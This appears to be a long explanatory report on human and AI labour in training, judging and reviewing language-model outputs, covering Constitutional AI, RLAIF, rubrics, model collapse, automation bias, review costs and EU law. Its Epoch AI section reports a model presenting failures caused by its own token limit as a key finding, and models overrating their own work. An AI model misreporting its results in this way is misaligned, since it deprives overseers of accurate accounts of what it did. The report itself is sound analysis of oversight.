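| Average correlation with intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

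On about three-quarters of the rubric items, answers of different quality earned the same points. The rubrics were apparently better for checking whether an answer contained certain material than for measuring how well the answer used it.

Comparisons also have a weakness, because lawyers may prefer an answer for its length. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. If that applied to the overall result, comparisons would beat chance by about 6 points instead of 17, close to the rubrics' 4. But some of the extra length may have reflected real quality, since thorough legal analysis often needs more words. The intended levels are also only a stand-in for quality, and different rubrics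 might have captured them better.

The study therefore supports using comparisons to rank finished legal work quickly, but it does not show that comparisons make better training rewards. A rubric can also show why an answer lost points, and once an expert has written it, an AI judge can apply it to any number of answers.

### What rubrics leave out

A rubric that lists only desirable content cannot catch an invented fact. An answer could mention all the right treatments, add a nonexistent drug interaction, and lose no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which used a model to insert errors into medical answers, reports that rubrics miss such hallucinations. Penalties for unsupported additions can help. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical benchmarks in which such penalties account for most of the difference between the leading models.

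Penalties need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues' original bicarbonate rubric includes the pitfall "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection, with a weight of −1. In training, however, they gave pitfalls a positive weight because they took each one to describe good behaviour. Applied literally here, that rule would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. In their tests, removing all the pitfalls did not change the score. They suspect that models write poor pitfalls because anticipating serious mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

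A rubric can also repeat a mistake from the request. One science question contains the word "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric gives points for explaining how "immulcifiers" change solubility. Someone who knows the subject would probably have noticed the mistake.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to fill such gaps by combining three scores. An AI judge marks each rubric item as met, partly met or not met, and separately scores the answer as a whole. Programs check exact requirements, such as word counts, which AI judges often get wrong. The reward is a weighted average of the three scores, or of the first two if the request has no exact requirements. Training on this reward raised four models' average scores on five tests by 4.7 to 8.7 points. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the requests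 alone, without expert answers or human comparisons.

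## Replacing human writers and raters with AI models

AI models now write requests, answer them and judge the answers, which covers every kind of work that trainers and raters did for InstructGPT. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model replaces people in making the comparisons used to train a reward model. The term comes from a 2022 Anthropic paper, in which people wrote the rules and a model applied them.

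### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often met sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that", because crowd workers had rewarded evasion. The company wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, which would therefore help with almost anything. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app for the job. The procedure then went as follows:

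1. The software asks the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model's critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
2. The software asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. The software repeats this until there are four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random.
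4. Anthropic fine-tunes a base model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. With large models, skipping the critique made little difference.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate model, the judge, receives both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. If the judge gives A 60%, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 points above B, and at 99% the gap would be 4.6 points.

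AI judges that reasoned in writing before choosing almost always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on those probabilities gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. However, the test favoured AI feedback, because the model trained on human labels was judged by a standard it had not been trained on. Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the earlier workers who supplied the human labels had simply chosen the less harmful reply.

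Too much training also made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. Changing a sentence is much quicker than collecting thousands of new labels, which is a practical advantage of the method.

### What people still decided

Bai and colleagues' statement that a list of principles was the only human oversight applies only to harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique itself. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommend that a wider group develop them in future.

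The judge had to decide which answer better fitted a principle, but it did not choose the principles. In Coyne's terms, the judge was an extension of the developer's judgement.

### AI and human labels on the same data

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, which Anthropic had not done. The researchers took existing collections of human comparisons and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. The model explained its reasoning before choosing, and it saw each pair in both orders because AI judges can favour an answer for its position. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a language model much smaller than PaLM 2 Large, and had people judge the results.

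| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to sensitive requests rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful replies, which is effectively a tie. The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time.

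Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length accounted for more than half of their advantage over it. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against the starting model fell to 61% and 59%. Length did not account for the tie between the two trained models.

The AI judge matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, even though this check used only pairs the human rater had been confident about. In one case, the judge misread a summary and marked it down for claiming that a woman had graduated from college, which the summary did not claim. Training on AI labels can still work as well as training on human labels if many of the judge's mistakes are scattered and cancel out.

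Better labels did improve the summaries. A more detailed prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

The judge did not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When the two were the same size, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting model were identical, and people preferred the trained model 66% of the time. These results fit the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

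The experiment covered summaries of Reddit posts and short conversations, which require little specialist knowledge. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI judge could replace a physician or a lawyer.

### Which jobs models have taken over

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that how far AI has replaced people, as of 2026, varies by stage of training. Models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations. The evidence is mixed on whether they can replace people in making comparisons. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and establish the right answers.

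Models began to replace people in writing demonstrations once they were as capable as GPT-4. Earlier ones such as Llama 2 were too unreliable to produce or check training data. InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 requests. Stanford's Alpaca, an early set of model-written examples from 2023, had 52,000, and OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million in 2025, with about 10 billion tokens. According to Lambert, few human writers can match the quality of a strong model's answers at this scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

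Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Its simplest form has a weakness: the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, including its mistakes. Developers increasingly avoid this with the method they use to combine specialist models, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher rates every token:

A = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

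If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, A is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. No human trainer could put a probability on every token of a long answer.

Lambert compares this with a result about learning to imitate an expert. If the learner sees only what the expert did, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long could bring a hundred times the error. If the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, the error can grow only in proportion to the length. The result does not strictly apply to language models, but the practical success of the newer method supports the idea behind it.

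Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones for comparisons, but leading companies treat their human preference data as a major competitive advantage. Nvidia, which has disclosed more than most, trained several models on a mix of AI feedback and human comparisons from Scale AI. Lambert suggests that human data may give companies finer control over a product's behaviour, but notes that nobody has studied this. Part of the advantage could also come from having realistic user requests, rather than from the human judgements.

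### Cheap labels and shared mistakes

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a comparison cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4. According to Lambert, by 2026 a human comparison cost at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while an AI comparison cost less than $0.01. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from AI.

Whether AI labels are worth their lower price depends on the kind of mistakes they contain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels can cancel out noise, as voting among raters does, but not bias, because biased errors all lean the same way.

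Suppose that each person picks the better answer 70% of the time on every kind of request, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that an AI judge is always right on 90% of requests and always wrong on the other 10%, where it picks the answer that sounds more confident over the more accurate one. Matching the accuracy of one AI label would take a majority vote of nine people, which would cost at least $9 instead of less than a cent. But a majority vote of 15 people would be right 95% of the time, and a larger group would be right even more often, while asking the same judge again would never correct its errors. RLHF with this judge would then make the problem worse by training the main model to sound confident.

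Human raters share some errors too, such as a liking for flattery, so the rule describes a difference of degree. An AI judge's verdicts can also vary. But when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 of their judge's verdicts, each based on freshly sampled reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%, perhaps because the randomness needed to vary the reasoning also made the reasoning worse.

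### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can also divide the work between people and AI. Lambert cites two 2025 studies, by Miranda and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. If 10% of 100,000 comparisons went to people at $1 each and the rest to an AI judge at $0.01 each, the total cost would be $10,900.

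Hard cases are difficult to identify. An AI judge's own uncertainty can help, but it would miss cases where the judge is confidently wrong. Finding those requires checking the judge against some human labels. Liu, Shi and Sun describe related work by Xia and colleagues (2026), who combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones and prove that this can recover people's preferences.

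In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to find a reward model's mistakes on a large scale. They gathered 40 million public comparisons, more than 99% of which contained requests or answers written by models. People verified a small share. The researchers tested the reward model on these verified comparisons, then searched the collection for others similar to those it got wrong. AI judges relabelled the comparisons found by this search, with similar human-verified ones in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers trained another reward model only on human-verified comparisons and used it to help filter the remaining millions.

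Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 verified pairs, but at their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, the total would be nearer 100,000. Either way, people checked at most about 2 per cent of the 26 million pairs in the final training set.

That small share mattered a great deal. In a test of the first round, filtering new comparisons with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Part of the human advantage came from better working conditions, as a separate test showed:

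| What annotators had | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also detailed rules, a search engine and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Annotators had to look up facts and have code run, and they could not simply copy an AI's verdict, so the best "human" labels were the joint work of people and AI. The researchers found AI more reliable than human annotators on maths and code, and note that annotators may not be experts in every type of problem. Without tools, people matched the verified labels on 81% of objective comparisons. AI judges alone matched 75%, and AI judges guided by human examples matched 93%. The 93% may overstate their accuracy, because the examples came from the same verified collection.

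### The human labels inside Rufus-Air

In September 2026, Amazon researchers published a complete training procedure that used no new human annotation (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*). They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. Their model beat the original developer's post-trained version on every reported test except creative writing. On IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, it scored 76.9%, compared with 33.6% for the developer's version.

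The procedure still depended on earlier human work at many points:

| Part of the training | Immediate source | Human work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million example answers | 17 public datasets, many with answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Exam and olympiad problems, users' conversations, code changes on GitHub |
| 14,000 requests with exact constraints | A model that varied and combined instructions | A hand-written pool of simple instructions |
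| 75,815 requests for the final stage | HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference collection | Conversations with crowd workers |
| Scores in the final stage | A Skywork-Reward-V2 model | The comparisons that annotators verified over nine months |

Some of the human influence is more indirect. Part of DeepSeek-R1's style, for example, came from annotators who had edited its first examples. Amazon trained only on the requests in HH-RLHF, not on the human preference labels.

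According to an AI judge, the final stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The borrowed reward model limited what this stage could teach because it could not reliably score answers to requests with complicated constraints. When Chang and colleagues tried a more varied set of requests, the main model got worse at science reasoning and instruction following. They settled on simpler requests, and they put the stage last to give the main model less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

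The benchmarks also relied on human work. Experts wrote the science questions in GPQA, and annotators confirmed that each of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified was clear and had fair tests. Rufus-Air is strong evidence that a developer can now train a competitive model without hiring annotators, but it doesn't show that the same model would exist if nobody had ever hired any.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

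Self-preference is a bias particular to AI judges. Lambert cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models favour their own outputs over those of other models. One possible reason is that a model generates text to which it assigns a high probability, and it may rate such familiar text more highly, as people do.

Showing each pair in both orders does not remove a judge model's bias toward its own answers. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. Averaging the results from both orders gives each answer 50%, as it should. But if the judge picks its own answer 60% of the time in either order, the average is still 60%.

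Self-preference can distort a ranking of models when one of them is also the judge. In training, it can pull the main model towards the judge's style, whether or not users like it. A second judge from another developer provides a check. But two judges can also err in opposite directions, as they did on images, and only people could then tell which was closer to the truth.

Developers try to avoid relying on any one model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the verdicts of several AI judges. When Chang and colleagues generated practice conversations, they had different models take turns as the assistant so that no single style would dominate. Researchers have also built models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus, but few published training procedures use them. Lambert thinks most developers don't need one, because the leading general models have already been trained extensively to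 judge. The exception is work that depends on private information.

### Model collapse

If models learn mainly from other models, errors and omissions could build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this by training successive generations of models on text from earlier ones. The outputs grew narrower and the rarest material disappeared first, an effect called model collapse.

Rare material can disappear when models are trained on other models' output, even if no model makes a mistake. Suppose one text in a collection of 1,000 mentions an obscure fact. A model that imitates the collection perfectly writes 1,000 new texts, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the fact. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a model trained only on those texts could not learn it. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's texts, the chance that the fact has vanished after ten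 generations is about 84%.

If developers instead keep the original 1,000 texts in every new collection, the fact cannot disappear from the data. Lambert cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that adding model-written data to real data, rather than replacing the real data, avoids collapse. Using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality also help. Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" because developers rarely train on one model's unfiltered output in a closed loop.

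Filtering can remove a false statement, but it cannot restore a fact that none of the texts contains, so it does not replace real data. Adding more model-written data does not necessarily help. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered comparisons to their small starting set, the reward model did no better than before. With filtering guided by human labels, the reward model kept improving as the collection grew.

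## Human checks on finished outputs

All the human work described so far happens before customers use a model. Once the model has written a letter, a program or a diagnosis, someone has to decide whether to rely on that output.

### Why training cannot guarantee one output

Training changes how often a model produces good outputs. In the earlier worked example, RLHF raised the chance of a good answer from 10% to 86%, so a user would still get the bad answer about one time in seven. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A developer can make the software always choose the most likely token, which makes the output repeatable but not necessarily correct.

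People need to check finished outputs even when a model has tested well, because tests measure average accuracy. If a model is right 99% of the time on a company's requests, about 10 of the next 1,000 outputs will be wrong, and nobody can tell from the test score which ones. Errors are more likely in long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. A person doesn't need to check a proof that a computer has verified, but must still read the statement it proves.

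### When a check pays

Reviewing an output is worth the cost if

p × L × c > R

Here p is the probability that the output contains an error, L is the cost of an uncaught error, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and R is the cost of reviewing one output.

An insurer might use a model to write letters to customers (all the numbers here are invented). Suppose 2% of the letters contain a serious mistake, and each mistake costs $200. A reviewer spends three minutes on each letter, which costs $1.50, and catches 60% of the mistakes. Review then saves 0.02 × $200 × 0.6 = $2.40 per letter, which is 90 cents more than it costs. It would lose money if the error rate fell below 1.25%, or if the reviewer caught fewer than 37.5% of the mistakes.

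As models improve, their errors may become rarer and the remaining ones harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes this pattern in a 91-task test. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources.

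R should include the time spent on repairs and false alarms. If checking and repairing an output takes longer than doing the job from scratch, the person should do it without the AI. The formula also expresses every harm as a sum of money, which works for an error in a refund letter but not for a fatal dose of a drug.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can deliver work that needs no fixing. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human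 help.

Epoch AI then graded the results against the checklist it would apply to an employee, where 100% means the task is fit to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% also does not mean that two-thirds of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

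In November, Epoch AI graded six models by hand, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An employer who relied on benchmarks would therefore have misjudged how much repair each model's work needed.

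Some faults would be easy to miss. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusions. Other faults were obvious. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but still produced a chart so full of information that it communicated nothing. In November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

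The models also preferred their own output to better human work, the same self-preference that distorts AI judges, so asking them to check themselves would not have been enough. Owen and Bye (2026) give a similar warning in the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which says that AI "will claim otherwise". They asked research agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

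Epoch AI wrote the standard and applied it to its own kind of work, with few tasks and one attempt at each, so another employer could get quite different results. Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making, and it dropped that task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Reviewers who follow the suggestion

The value of c is the hardest to know. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether people who read an AI's output judge it independently, as many organisations assume. In the study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with possible labels including family influence, mistrust of vaccines and unmet needs. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw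 labels that GPT-4 had proposed. These suggestions appeared either in a list below the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted labels in the form.

The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
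| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting them produced the most unanimous agreement. The suggestions did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better.

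These labels have no answer key, so the experiment measures how much the suggestions influenced people, not whether the labels were wrong. Some suggestions may have drawn attention to a theme people would otherwise have missed. But the influence was strong enough to change a researcher's conclusions. People found that only 4 of the 200 excerpts mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data when they worked without suggestions, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's list in front of them.

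Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those chosen by the majority of people, using F1, a score that accounts for both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. A company that measured accuracy by how often its reviewers overruled the model would make the same mistake of judging the model against answers it had influenced. Adding reviewers would not help much if they all saw the same suggestion, as with raters who copy the same AI.

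Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, a reviewer who agrees with wrong suggestions most of the time offers little protection against errors.

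*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on the affected ones. The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from being misled.

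An organisation can measure c, the share of errors a reviewer catches, by planting known errors among the outputs, much as developers hide gold items among raters' tasks. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, c is about 60%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's. This keeps their judgement independent but loses most of the time the model was supposed to save.

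### Review at a company that doubled its output

In software development, a programmer traditionally submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

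The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The company handled the extra reviews mainly with automatic reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
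| Only a human approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Nearly all the human review that disappeared was therefore written review. The typical reviewer still commented about three times a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but they look the same in the record as a quick click.

He and colleagues cite two measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. Both measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that becomes hard to maintain, so they are weak evidence about slower damage. The company may also have given AI the safer changes.

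The steady numbers have at least three possible explanations. The automatic reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the lost human reviews may never have caught much, or the defects may not have surfaced yet. In the first two cases, the company was right to save its reviewers' time. But review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a count of reverted changes would not measure the loss of that benefit.

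Public software projects show a milder version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, and this barely changed over time. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work already received less review than other people's in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use.

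### Fewer checks as evidence builds up

A regulator can start with a check on every output and relax it as results come in. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 follows this plan. It lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages:

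| Patients | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews decisions afterwards |
| From then on | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This keeps L low and makes the second stage defensible, because a physician can usually correct a poor choice after treatment has begun.

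The number of prescriptions checked at each stage determines how low an error rate a clean record can support. Suppose that physicians notice every wrong prescription. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none among the first 100, so a clean record at that point is good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. A clean record after 500 prescriptions would lower the limit to about 0.6%. If physicians notice only half of the errors, both limits double. Over-reliance on the system therefore lets errors through and also makes the system look ready for less supervision.

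The evidence for safety depends on how often the physicians changed a prescription and whether they would have noticed a bad one, not on reaching the 100th patient. The record also applies only to the system and patients it came from, so a new version of the model or a longer list of drugs would be a reason to go back to the first stage.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Using a chatbot to draft an email is ordinarily not high-risk.

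Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on machines. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

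The Act does not require a person to approve every output. It comes closest to that for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider it.

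Under another article of the AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule gives publishers a reason to have someone read the text but doesn't specify how carefully. Legal duties to review generally have this problem, because an inspector can easily confirm that a reviewer exists but needs a test like the one with planted errors to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

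### Every output or a sample

The argument for checking every output is that some mistakes cause irreversible harm. Checking a sample shows how often a system makes mistakes, but it doesn't protect a patient whose wrong prescription was not in the sample. Someone must also answer for the decision, and a person who has read the output can do that better than one who has seen only a monthly error rate.

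However, a rule that a person must check everything can defeat itself. When outputs multiply faster than reviewers, each one gets less attention, as the silent approvals at the software company suggest. The insurer's letters show an alternative. Suppose an automatic check flags 20% of the letters, and these contain 80% of the mistakes. Per 1,000 letters, the results are:

| | Review everything | Review flagged letters only |
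|---|---|---|
| Letters reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost of review | $1,500 | $300 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 20 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Losses avoided | $2,400 | $1,920 |
| Net benefit | $900 | $1,620 |

Reviewing only the flagged letters catches fewer mistakes but brings nearly twice the net benefit. If the reviewer used some of the time saved to read the flagged letters more carefully and caught 75% of their mistakes instead of 60%, they would catch 12 mistakes, the same number as when reviewing every letter.

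This depends on a check that finds most of the mistakes. A program could catch most wrong amounts in a letter by comparing them with the customer's account. A second AI model is less dependable, because it may miss the same mistakes as the first. In the labelling experiment, Llama's F1 score was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone. The two models therefore agreed with each other more than either did with people, so Llama would have approved many labels that most people rejected.

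Reviewing random samples of the unflagged letters would show whether the automatic check still works. In the example, 0.5% of these letters contain a mistake. If a change to the model raised that to 5%, a sample of 60 would include at least one mistake 95% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes would notice at least one 84% of the time. Some customers would receive wrong letters before the insurer found the problem, but it can put those right with an apology and a payment.

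A person therefore needs to check every finished output only where a single mistake could do serious and lasting harm, no automatic test can rule that mistake out, and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to catch it. If the reviewer lacks either, having them approve each output adds little safety, and the organisation should produce fewer outputs or not use the system for the task. For most other work, automatic checks and careful sampling are enough. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

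## Who does the work, what it costs and how far developers depend on it

Insurers and hospitals usually have their own staff review a model's finished outputs. Model developers mostly outsource the human work in training to data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit freelancers to write examples, compare answers and draft rubrics.

### How a developer buys human judgements

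Lambert compares finding a vendor to trying to buy Nvidia's newest chips, because supply is short and it helps to know people. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new company may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business.

The customer and the vendor sign a contract and agree on instructions, a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. Standard terms often forbid customers from publishing what they make with the data, which may help explain why so little human preference data is public. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked for.

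Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer that wants comparisons in maths or programming must book early. The data arrive in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration and discards more of the data from them than from later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

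Discarded work raises the price of each usable comparison. A developer paying $5 per comparison gets 100,000 for $500,000. If it discards half of the first two weeks' work and a tenth of the rest, about 77,000 remain, at roughly $6.50 each.

An inexperienced team can lose much more. If its training software isn't ready, it can't find out in time whether the instructions work, and it has to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a model it doubts. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never reach a final model. Demonstrations are easier to buy because they don't depend on the current model's outputs, so they don't go stale as comparisons do. The same should be true of new requests and very hard tasks, which Lambert describes as the other main use of human data today.

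### From general raters to specialists

Early chat products relied heavily on people without specialist training. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor with an office in Nairobi, had paid Kenyan workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. NBC News reported in May 2023 that contractors in the United States who helped train OpenAI's models earned $15 an hour.

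According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), Scale AI already had hundreds of thousands of people labelling data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots when it needed 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. It turned to Mercor, a year-old staffing agency that used language models to read applications and interview candidates. Mercor received so many similar requests that it became a data vendor itself.

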